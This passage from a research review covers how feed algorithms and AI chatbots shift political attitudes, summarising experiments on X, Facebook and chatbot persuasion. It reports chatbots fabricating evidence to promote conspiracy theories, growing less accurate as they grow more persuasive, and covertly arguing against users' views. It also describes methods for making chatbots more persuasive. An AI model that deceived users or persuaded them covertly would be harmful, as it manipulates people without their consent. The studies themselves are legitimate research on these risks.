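Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own algorithm. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three-quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned people within each group to a feed, so they could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off separately.

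Turning on the algorithmic feed moved some political opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations.

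The algorithm had no effect on affective polarisation or on which party people identified with. The estimated effect on a combined measure of the two was close to zero (−0.004 SD). So the algorithm changed people's views on particular issues without making them dislike the other party more.

Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The index moved by 0.017 SD in the conservative direction, although one would have expected people to move back the other way. A lack of data doesn't explain this, since about three times as many people took part in this half of the experiment.

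Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed about 20% more conservative posts and 27% more posts from political activists, but 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they later returned to a chronological feed. The researchers found that the chronological feeds these people would have had after the study contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

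This would explain why switching off Facebook's algorithm in 2020 had so little effect. Facebook users had already spent years choosing friends, groups and pages with the algorithm's help. But people who opt for a chronological feed are unusual and may react differently to an algorithm. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still matter.

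In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the effects seem to come from engagement and amplification, not from direct ideological persuasion. He is right that the algorithm did not persuade people directly, since it wrote none of the posts. But people did change their minds, and activists they found through the algorithm most likely persuaded them. Quattrociocchi also warns that ranking by engagement could favour a different political side in another country.

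The shift in opinion seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to be sure. If the difference is real, it resembles the pattern in the studies of VK and *The Birth of a Nation*, where a medium had the most effect in places already inclined towards its message.

### Five alternative algorithms on three platforms

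Attitudes may not change much in ten days or seven weeks. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a six-month experiment with 9,386 Americans during and after the 2024 presidential election. Their browser extension worked on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Each participant received either the platforms' normal ranking or one of five alternatives designed to bring people together or inform them.

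One alternative promoted posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning. Another did this and also ranked insults and moral outrage lower. A third replaced some political posts with ones that defied stereotypes, such as a conservative praising a Democrat. A fourth replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. The last added posts from 95 reliable news organisations.

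Together, the five algorithms reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD, equivalent to moving a person from the middle of the population to about the 51st percentile. All five estimates were reductions, but only two were statistically significant on their own. Adding news reduced polarisation by 0.044 SD, and promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones reduced it by 0.042 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt less warmth towards their own.

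The treatment was weaker than "six months on three platforms" suggests. The algorithms started at different times in September and October, so participants had spent three or four months with them by the final survey in January. The extension worked only in desktop browsers, where participants spent an average of less than nine minutes a day on the three platforms combined. Most people use social media mainly on their phones, where participants' feeds stayed the same. A platform that changed everyone's feed on every device might have a larger effect.

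The algorithms increased use of X by about 19 seconds a day, while use of Facebook fell by 22 seconds and use of Reddit by 12. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that received extra news or posts that defied stereotypes. A company that made its feed less divisive could therefore lose some goodwill, even if its users spent almost as much time on the platform.

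Stray and colleagues also asked about support for partisan violence, which makes theirs the most relevant of these experiments to the question of violence. They asked when it was acceptable to send threatening messages to the other party's leaders, and how far violence was justified in pursuit of political goals. The algorithms had no significant effect. The estimate was an increase of 0.020 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.015 to 0.055, so the data leave little room for a substantial reduction. (The paper's appendix gives two versions of the question about violence, one about the respondent's own party and one about the other party, so it is unclear exactly what people were answering.)

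The algorithms also did not change how much people thought the other party supported violence. Karell suspects that online material leads to attacks by changing what people think they can get away with. If so, it would be more useful to ask people what they think their own side would tolerate, but the survey did not include that question.

### Leaving Facebook

In deactivation experiments, researchers pay people to leave a platform for a while. These experiments test the effect of having access to the platform rather than the effect of how it ranks posts. In the United States, Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections made people's views on policy less polarised, but did not clearly change how much they disliked the other party.

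A larger study, in which people left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election, was less conclusive. Leaving Facebook seemed to reduce support for Trump by 2.6 percentage points, but the effect was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a shift of this size could decide an election, so even a very large study can miss effects that would matter to a country.

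The American studies took place in a country with strong partisan hostility but no recent civil war. Nejla Asimovic and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats had fought a war in the 1990s. The researchers asked people to leave Facebook for a week in July 2019, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. At the end of the week, those who left had lower regard for other ethnic groups than those who stayed, even though leaving may have spared them a lot of nationalist posts.

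The effect was strongest among people who lived mostly among their own ethnic group. Facebook may have been one of the few places where they met anyone else, so leaving it meant more time with neighbours, family and television that shared one point of view. The study had only a few hundred participants and covered an unusual week. When Asimovic and colleagues repeated it in Cyprus, another ethnically divided country, they found no clear effect on average. The Bosnian result still shows that taking a platform away from people in a divided society can make their attitudes worse, because what replaces it may be worse, but it is not a reason to think that Facebook generally improves ethnic relations.

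### Effects on whole networks

All these experiments changed the feeds or habits of a small number of people while everyone around them carried on as before. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think this makes them a poor guide to how platforms affect societies. They compare the problem to a power grid. If researchers increase the load on a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates, so they may conclude that heavy demand doesn't cause blackouts. If they increase the load on enough substations to cause a blackout, the treatment and control groups both lose power, and researchers comparing the two would still find no difference.

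A trial that gives some users chronological feeds could underestimate the effect of ranking on violence, because those users could join a riot that ranked feeds had helped to start. It could also miss part of ranking's effect on what people write. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of every 100 posts in a ranked feed are hostile, compared with 30 in a chronological feed, because most people are still writing for readers with ranked feeds. A trial that moves a few users to the chronological feed will find that ranking adds 10 hostile posts per 100. If the platform moved everyone, angry posts would get less attention, and people might write only 10 hostile posts in every 100. The full effect of ranking would then be 30 hostile posts per 100, three times what the trial found.

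There is some evidence that writers respond to such rewards. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a study by Jeremy Frimer and others, which found that incivility among American politicians on Twitter had risen by 23%. Frimer's team attributed this partly to politicians learning that rude tweets got more approval. This fits what European parties told Facebook about their turn to angrier posts. Still, nobody knows how large the effect on a whole network would be. Stray and colleagues expect that their algorithms would work better if a platform applied them to everyone. That is plausible, but writers might also learn to produce posts that the software rates as constructive when they aren't.

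A related objection is that removing a cause may not undo its effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that long-time users of the language app Duolingo would still speak the language after a week without it, which would not mean the app had taught them nothing. The asymmetry on X looks like an example of this. It makes the null results from switching off Facebook's algorithm weaker evidence that the algorithm had no effect, and deactivation studies face the same difficulty.

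To get around the network problem, researchers would have to assign whole clusters of friends and relatives to the same feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no social media experiment that has done so. They recommend combining trials with observational studies and computer models of how posts spread, as climate scientists and conservation biologists do when they can't experiment on the whole system. The natural experiments on hate crime compare whole towns and counties, so they capture some of the effects that pass between people, but they don't isolate the effect of ranking.

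Their criticism is a good reason not to treat a null result as proof that ranking is harmless, but it isn't evidence of harm. Models of a whole network depend on assumptions about how people influence each other, and those assumptions are hard to check for something as rare as political violence.

### Meta's emergency measures

Another problem with the 2020 experiments is that Meta made emergency changes to Facebook's normal ranking around the election to reduce the spread of untrustworthy news. In a 2024 letter to Science, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta made these changes during the chronological-feed experiment. For part of the study, the control group therefore had a version of the algorithm that limited untrustworthy news more than usual.

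Meta's emergency measures matter most for the comparison of untrustworthy content, where the chronological feed looked worse than the algorithm partly because Meta had temporarily improved the algorithm. The measures could also have hidden an effect on attitudes, if Facebook's usual ranking was more polarising than the emergency version. But nobody knows whether it was, and the experiment began several weeks before the election, so the measures don't explain the whole result. The experiment is best read as a test of Facebook's ranking during an election in which the company was trying to prevent trouble. The results could be very different in a country where Facebook makes no such effort, as in Myanmar before 2018.

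Independent researchers have this problem too, because a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling them. Gauthier and colleagues list this among their study's limitations. Piccardi and colleagues partly avoided the problem by controlling the changes themselves, but they still depended on X's algorithm to supply the posts.

### Attitudes and violence

None of these experiments measured violence. Stray and colleagues asked about support for partisan violence, but many people who say in a survey that violence is justified will never hurt anyone. Affective polarisation is further still from actual violence. Stray and colleagues note that scholars disagree about whether it leads to political violence or even to weaker support for democratic rules.

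The participants were also not the people most likely to become violent. Most came from survey panels, and many had to install software that recorded what they saw online, which someone planning an attack would probably refuse to do. Two-thirds of Piccardi and colleagues' sample were Democrats, and 43% of Stray and colleagues' participants had a college degree. A sample of 9,386 people is also far too small to reveal a change in the rate of political attacks.

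## Controlled experiments on persuasion by chatbots

Altering Americans' social media feeds for months barely changed how much they disliked the other party, but a single conversation with a chatbot often moves opinion by 10 points or more on a 100-point scale. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. In the chatbot experiments, they mostly ask people whether they agree with a policy or a factual claim, usually minutes after those people hear the argument for it.

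### The standard design

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, whose final version appeared in *Science* in 2025, uses the same design as most of the other experiments.

1. A participant rates their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100.
2. Software assigns the participant by chance to a treatment group or a control group.
3. In the treatment group, the participant exchanges written messages with a language model that has instructions to argue for the statement. People in the control group have no such conversation, or chat with a model about something harmless.
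4. Both groups rate the statement again.
5. Weeks or months later, the researchers ask participants to rate it once more.

In simplified form, the researchers then estimate:

post(i) = α + β · pre(i) + τ · T(i) + e(i)

Here pre(i) and post(i) are person i's ratings before and after the conversation, and T(i) is 1 in the treatment group and 0 in the control group. The constant α and the coefficient β account for people's initial ratings, τ is the persuasive effect, and e(i) is the unexplained remainder. Random assignment would also make a simple comparison of final ratings valid, but including the initial ratings makes the estimate much more precise because they vary so widely.

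The researchers recruited British adults online for these experiments and paid them a fixed fee. Participants could leave after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The researchers tested 19 models on 707 political issues. They estimated that using ten times as much computing power in the first stage of a model's training adds 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. The changes developers make after that stage can matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which were probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

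The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many models of this size run on a laptop, so the large AI companies' safeguards would not stop a propagandist who used one. Giving the chatbot personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average.

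Each chatbot was also given one of eight strategies. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for chatbots told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than this basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

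Most of the claims (81%) were rated accurate, but the changes that made the chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time with the facts-and-evidence strategy, against 78% with the other strategies. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining everything that worked would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average chatbot. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, against 16% for the average chatbot.

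False claims don't seem to have made these chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but moved opinion no further. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, David Rand, a senior author of the study, said the false claims appear because a model pushed to keep making claims runs out of accurate ones and starts "grasping at straws".

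### AI against expert humans

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as chatbots, in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders were 132 ordinary members of the public, 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters (including four world champions) and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically already held about 10,000 such conversations.

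The researchers let the debaters choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters still scored 8.3 points, well below the AI's score of about 13. The other groups did worse, with 7.2 points for the tournament winners, 6.9 for the canvassers and 4.7 for the ordinary people. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

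Practice didn't help much. 43 of the debaters spent eight hours using a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 50% more claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could be chance.

The AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly their message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message in 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

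The restriction changed length, speed and number of claims at once, so it can't show which mattered. The number of claims is a good candidate, because it accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether they felt their partner had made things up.

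The AI's advantage over good debaters came from writing more, not from writing more persuasive messages. Quantity matters most in typed conversation. The website also stopped people from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply, so campaigners with prepared answers might do somewhat better than these experts did.

The last experiment measured donations. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. However, the canvassers had to make their appeal in writing, and the result might be different in speech or on a doorstep.

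### Voters in three countries

Another group that included Rand tested whether chatbots could change how people vote and published the results in Nature in December 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 presidential election. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

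The effects on American voters were small. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters* reports that, on a 100-point scale of preference, the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, and the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. This doesn't mean that 2.3% or 3.9% of voters changed sides.

The shifts were larger in Canada and Poland, and largest in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that opposition voters moved by 10 points or more in many cases. Firm opinions may be harder to change, which would help explain this pattern, since by 2024 almost every American had an opinion of Trump but probably few had thought much about psychedelics.

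The chatbots had instructions to stick to facts, and they were less persuasive when they didn't use evidence. But in all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

### Why a meta-analysis found no advantage for AI

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference between AI and human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 on a scale similar to standard deviations. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments with debaters and canvassers, because the meta-analysis covers only research published by May 2025. Seven of its 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five of those seven used versions of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by then.

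The results also varied a lot around the average, and about three-quarters of that variation was more than chance would produce. Hölbling and colleagues think that the model, the subject and the type of conversation explain most of it, though 12 comparisons are too few to separate these influences. Their result fits the experiment with the slowed-down AI quite well. If AI's advantage lies in making many claims quickly, it should mostly disappear when each side writes one short message.

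Researchers also disagree about how much conversation helps. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive and personalised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found a larger advantage for conversation, possibly because its chatbots were instructed to argue with facts and a longer exchange has room for more facts.

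### Promoting and debunking conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a better test than political policies of whether AI can persuade people of something false, because most policies have some true arguments in their favour and most conspiracy theories have very few. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued either for the theory or against it. Fact-checking software rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

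The researchers first tested a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The ordinary version promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. One participant started out 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After the ordinary GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, this rose to 99%, and during the conversation the participant wrote that "we need to stand up to people in power".

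A second conversation, in which the model corrected its own false claims, lowered that participant's belief to 10%. In general, corrections left people believing the theories less than they had at the start. But the researchers who had arranged the deception provided the correction immediately, and a real propagandist would not provide one.

Costello and colleagues then told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims among those supporting a conspiracy theory fell from 23% to 6%, and the increase in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Debunking worked about as well as before. In 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't, and often argued against it instead. The remaining effect came largely from true facts presented in a misleading way, which fact-checkers will find harder to deal with than lies.

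Requiring the model to tell the truth made it less persuasive here, whereas allowing it to lie made it no more persuasive in the experiments on policy. This is probably because a model can find plenty of true material for an argument about taxes or schools, but little to support the claim that the moon landing was faked.

Developers can make a big difference to how their models affect people's beliefs. In the last experiment, the researchers told four newer models to promote the theory and said they could invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 increased belief in the theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 promoted the theory in only about a fifth of conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

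Participants in the same experiment were also asked to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After promotion, it rose by at most 9 points, and the increases could be due to chance. People whom a chatbot had partly convinced were apparently still reluctant to say so in public. That would limit the harm if Karell is right that online material leads to violence mainly through social norms.

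### From attitudes to action

People can hold an opinion about a policy without acting on it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and behaviour in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A chatbot tried to persuade them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The chatbot increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

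The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Providing facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. The best was a mixture of all the strategies, at 23.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signatures. The second experiment could easily have missed a moderate correlation, because it tested only eight strategies and they differed little in how many signatures they produced. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that a chatbot that moves opinion by 13 points will change behaviour to match.

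Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who already had. In Russia, VK likewise increased hate crime only where nationalism was already strong. If the petition result holds more widely, an extremist movement might find a chatbot more useful for getting sympathisers to act than for winning converts.

But signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk. When the researchers asked participants to raise money by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, the chatbot added an average of 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when one of the eight petitions was excluded. These results provide little evidence about whether chatbots can persuade people to do things that could lead to prison.

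### Hostility and support for violence

Researchers have mostly used chatbots to try to reduce hostility between groups. There seems to be no published experiment on whether a chatbot can make people more hostile to another group or more willing to support violence.

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had American partisans talk to a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party. In one of their five experiments, Democrats who spent ten minutes discussing the environment with a "Republican" chatbot rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17 among those who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot. In another experiment, participants had to choose between talking to a real supporter of the other party and spending three minutes thinking about their own death. Talking to the chatbot beforehand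 raised the share who chose the conversation from 61% to 67%.

The chatbots seem to have worked by correcting Democrats' mistaken belief that Republicans cared much less about the environment than they really did. The chatbot was also more extreme than the average Republican, but closer to the truth than Democrats had imagined. A chatbot that played a vicious caricature might well have the opposite effect, but Lira Luttges and colleagues did not test one.

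In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 1,983 Americans that varied both the party a chatbot claimed to support and whether it agreed with the participant. Affective polarisation was 5.3 points lower among people who had talked to a friendly opponent than among those who had talked to a like-minded ally, but the conversations did not change participants' own positions on the issue. No group had a neutral conversation, so it is unclear how much of the gap arose because the ally made people more partisan. This matters because, as Kim and colleagues point out, chatbots that agree with their users could reinforce what partisans already think.

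In two experiments with 1,035 people, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had chatbots argue against participants' most polarised political views, which made those views less extreme. When the chatbot showed that it was listening, participants also felt better about people who disagreed with them.

One experiment did measure support for political violence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) recruited 1,042 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory about the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, about a week after it happened. A chatbot that argued against the theory reduced their belief by about 7 points but had no effect on their support for political violence. Support averaged 12.1 after debunking and 12.0 after an irrelevant chat, so close to the bottom of the scale that it had little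 room to fall. There was plenty of room for it to rise, but the experiment used a chatbot meant to calm people down.

The study closest to a test of incitement had no human participants. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one language model could make another's beliefs more extreme while the second played a person with a given background and psychology. The first model succeeded, especially when its messages matched what the character already believed. This is a useful hypothesis about people, but a model playing a person may be much easier to radicalise than a real one.

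Ethical concerns are an obvious reason for the gap. The conspiracy experiments suggest that researchers could study the question by correcting the message straight afterwards, but a failed correction would be more serious if the message had been about killing people.

### How long the effects last

Most of a conversation's effect disappears, but how quickly depends on what the researchers measured. The table's figure for voters comes from PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

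| Experiment | What it measured | Time until follow-up | How much of the effect remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Policy opinions | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Nature study of voters (PsyPost) | Candidate preference | More than 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert humans | Policy opinions | 5 to 10 months | About 14% |
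| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert humans | Donations | 4.5 months | None detectable |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Warmth towards the other party | 1 week | About a tenth, possibly none |
| Kim and colleagues | Affective polarisation | At least 4 weeks | None detectable |

In the longest follow-up, most of a year after a 14-minute conversation, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. It is fairly remarkable that any effect lasted that long, but the AI's lead over human persuaders had shrunk from more than 5 points to 1.5. Because the effects faded so much, anyone who wanted to keep a population persuaded would have to keep talking to people.

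Nobody knows whether the persuasive effects of repeated conversations would accumulate. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) gives one reason to doubt it. In an online quiz, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid humans at persuading people to choose both right and wrong answers, but its influence weakened over repeated interactions, while the humans' influence did not.

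Evidence that persuasion fades is also less reassuring about riots than about elections. The rumours that set off attacks in Myanmar did so within days, so it would have made little difference if everyone had stopped believing them a month later.

### Paid attention, demand effects and the choice of issue

The participants in these experiments had agreed to talk about politics with a stranger or a chatbot for pay, which was about £12 an hour in the experiments with expert humans. Simon argues that outside a study, getting people to listen is the hard part, and the chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks had far less effect than one open conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see a message usually varies much more than its persuasiveness.

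Some participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. People in the Nature study knew the AI would try to persuade them. Demand effects probably don't explain the results on policy opinions, because people have little reason to keep giving polite answers for ten months. They also don't easily explain why people in the conspiracy experiments reported believing a theory more without becoming much more eager to share it.

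The effects on warmth are more open to this objection, because they faded within weeks and because someone who has just had a pleasant chat with a "Republican" can easily guess the purpose of the next question. Kim and colleagues cite research in which telling participants the purpose of an experiment hardly changed the results, but they still treat the immediate effects they measured as an upper limit on any lasting change.

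The choice of issues probably made persuasion look easier than it is. In its first experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* used policies with moderate public support, so that opinions could move in both directions. The debaters picked issues on which they expected to be persuasive, and the AI argued about the same ones. The conspiracy experiments used only theories that participants were unsure about. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that people conceded more slowly in political conversations than in non-political ones, and its political conversations also contained more fear. Hatred of a minority is usually tied to fear and to people's sense of who they are, so it is probably harder to create in ten minutes than support for a new policy. Inflaming that hatred in someone who already feels it may not be much harder than creating such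 support.

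## AI persuasion in ordinary use

Outside an experiment, people mostly open a chatbot to get something done, and they can close it if it starts arguing with them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran their eight-week experiment to find out how much chatbots still persuade people under those conditions.

### The eight-week experiment

The researchers assigned 3,160 people by chance to three groups.

1. The covert group used a custom-built chatbot. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, it argued against the user's existing view without revealing that it was doing so.
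2. The control group used an unmodified chatbot.
3. The overt group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

In a hypothetical example, the policy is a higher minimum wage, and a user who supports it asks for help with a café's budget. The covert chatbot does the sums and adds that higher wages often force small cafés to cut staff. It would not make this argument to a user who never mentioned wages.

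Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 SD (1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question), while the single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 SD (21 points). Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because they assign people to an openly persuasive conversation, and chatbot users don't have to take part in one.

This reasoning holds for a campaign that has to win people's attention. It is less reassuring about a company that already runs a popular chatbot, because the company could persuade users covertly, without anyone's consent.

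The small average shift also has two possible explanations. It would be about 0.034 SD if the covert arguments were as strong as the open conversation but only about 9% of users ever raised the topic, or if everyone raised the topic but the covert arguments were about a tenth as strong. In the first case, covert arguments on a subject that people discuss with chatbots every day could produce a much larger shift. Most people probably don't bring up any one economic policy very often in eight weeks, so lack of opportunity may partly explain the small average.

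The estimate is also imprecise. If the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error would typically be around 0.05 SD either way, so the true effect could be close to zero or more than twice the estimate. Even at the high end, it would be far smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

### What a longer or wider experiment might find

Eight weeks is short compared with the years people spend using a chatbot. If the effect kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about 0.22 SD after a year. But it might stop growing once users had heard the main arguments, or shrink if they noticed the slant.

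The covert chatbot also always argued against the user's existing view. Someone trying to cause trouble might prefer to encourage people who were already hostile, among whom VK and *The Birth of a Nation* seem to have had most of their effect. An experiment on changing minds about an economic policy can't show how well such encouragement would work.

A modified chatbot in a trial is easier to escape than one that everyone uses, because participants can still read the news or talk to friends whose chatbots have no hidden agenda. Badouard (2026), in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »*, cites the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld, who argued in the 1950s that media influence people mostly indirectly. On this view, a few "opinion leaders" in each group follow the media and discuss what they learn, and everyone else is swayed mainly by people they know. If only one person in a group used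 a slanted chatbot, friends would therefore dampen its effect, but if they all used it, they might repeat its arguments to each other. Experiments on social media feeds also miss this possible group effect.

Some conversations with chatbots are public. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes how people on X regularly call on Grok, the platform's chatbot, to check disputed claims and settle arguments in political threads. Other readers of the thread can see Grok's answers, so a slanted answer could influence people who never asked the question and make one side appear to have won.

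### How many people would accept an argument?

Whether covert or overt persuasion is the larger threat depends on how many people each can reach. If covert persuasion moves all users by c points, and an open conversation moves the people who accept it by o points, the two have the same total effect when the share who accept is

s = c / o

With the yes-or-no results, s = 1 / 21, or about 5%. On a platform with 100 million users, the covert chatbot would change the answers of about a million people. Open conversations would need about 4.8 million willing users to do the same. If 1% of users accepted, open conversations would move the average by 0.2 points. If 20% accepted, they would move it by 4.2 points, about four times as much as the covert chatbot.

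The 5% break-even share is rough. The covert effect of 1 point is rounded, and using the results in standard deviations gives a share of about 9% (0.034 / 0.36). The share would also rise if the open conversation's effect faded. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. At that rate, the 21 points would become about 8, and roughly 12% of users would have to accept.

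Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can make it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure in conversations about 60 British policy issues. Before some conversations, participants saw a card that said the chatbot intended to persuade them and reproduced its instructions. Compared with no disclosure, the card reduced persuasion by about 6 points on the issues where people were harder to persuade and by about 8 on the rest. A simpler label made little difference. An earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues found no difference between a chatbot that said it was an AI and one that claimed to be human. People seem to care much more about what a chatbot is trying to do than about whether it is a machine.

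A chatbot's reputation also affects how persuasive it is. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants had been told that it was biased against their party. Politicians have a motive to accuse any chatbot that disagrees with them of bias, so a chatbot caught promoting one side's views would probably lose some of its influence over the other side.

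The available figures suggest that few people will talk to a persuasive chatbot when invited. When Chen and colleagues showed 8,253 people on Meta's platforms an advertisement offering $1 for a conversation with a chatbot, 73 of them (0.9%) sent it at least two messages. Tadepalli reports that 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted in the 2026 American midterm elections replied to its texting chatbot. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 21 points, the average shift among the targeted voters would have been less than 0.4 points.

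People also resent attempts to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that persuasive outreach made people in Britain less willing to take part. The estimate for the United States was similar but narrowly missed statistical significance. People in both countries saw persuasive outreach as a greater threat to their freedom.

All these figures come from advertisements, texts and surveys. Many more people might accept an offer to discuss an election if it came from a chatbot they already liked and used every day. Sometimes the user starts the conversation, so the chatbot doesn't have to persuade them to have it. Badouard reports that searching for information is now the main use of generative AI in France, though that includes searches about train times as well as pensions. He wonders how many French voters will ask a chatbot whom to vote for on the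 day of the presidential election in April 2027.

### The cost of persuading a voter

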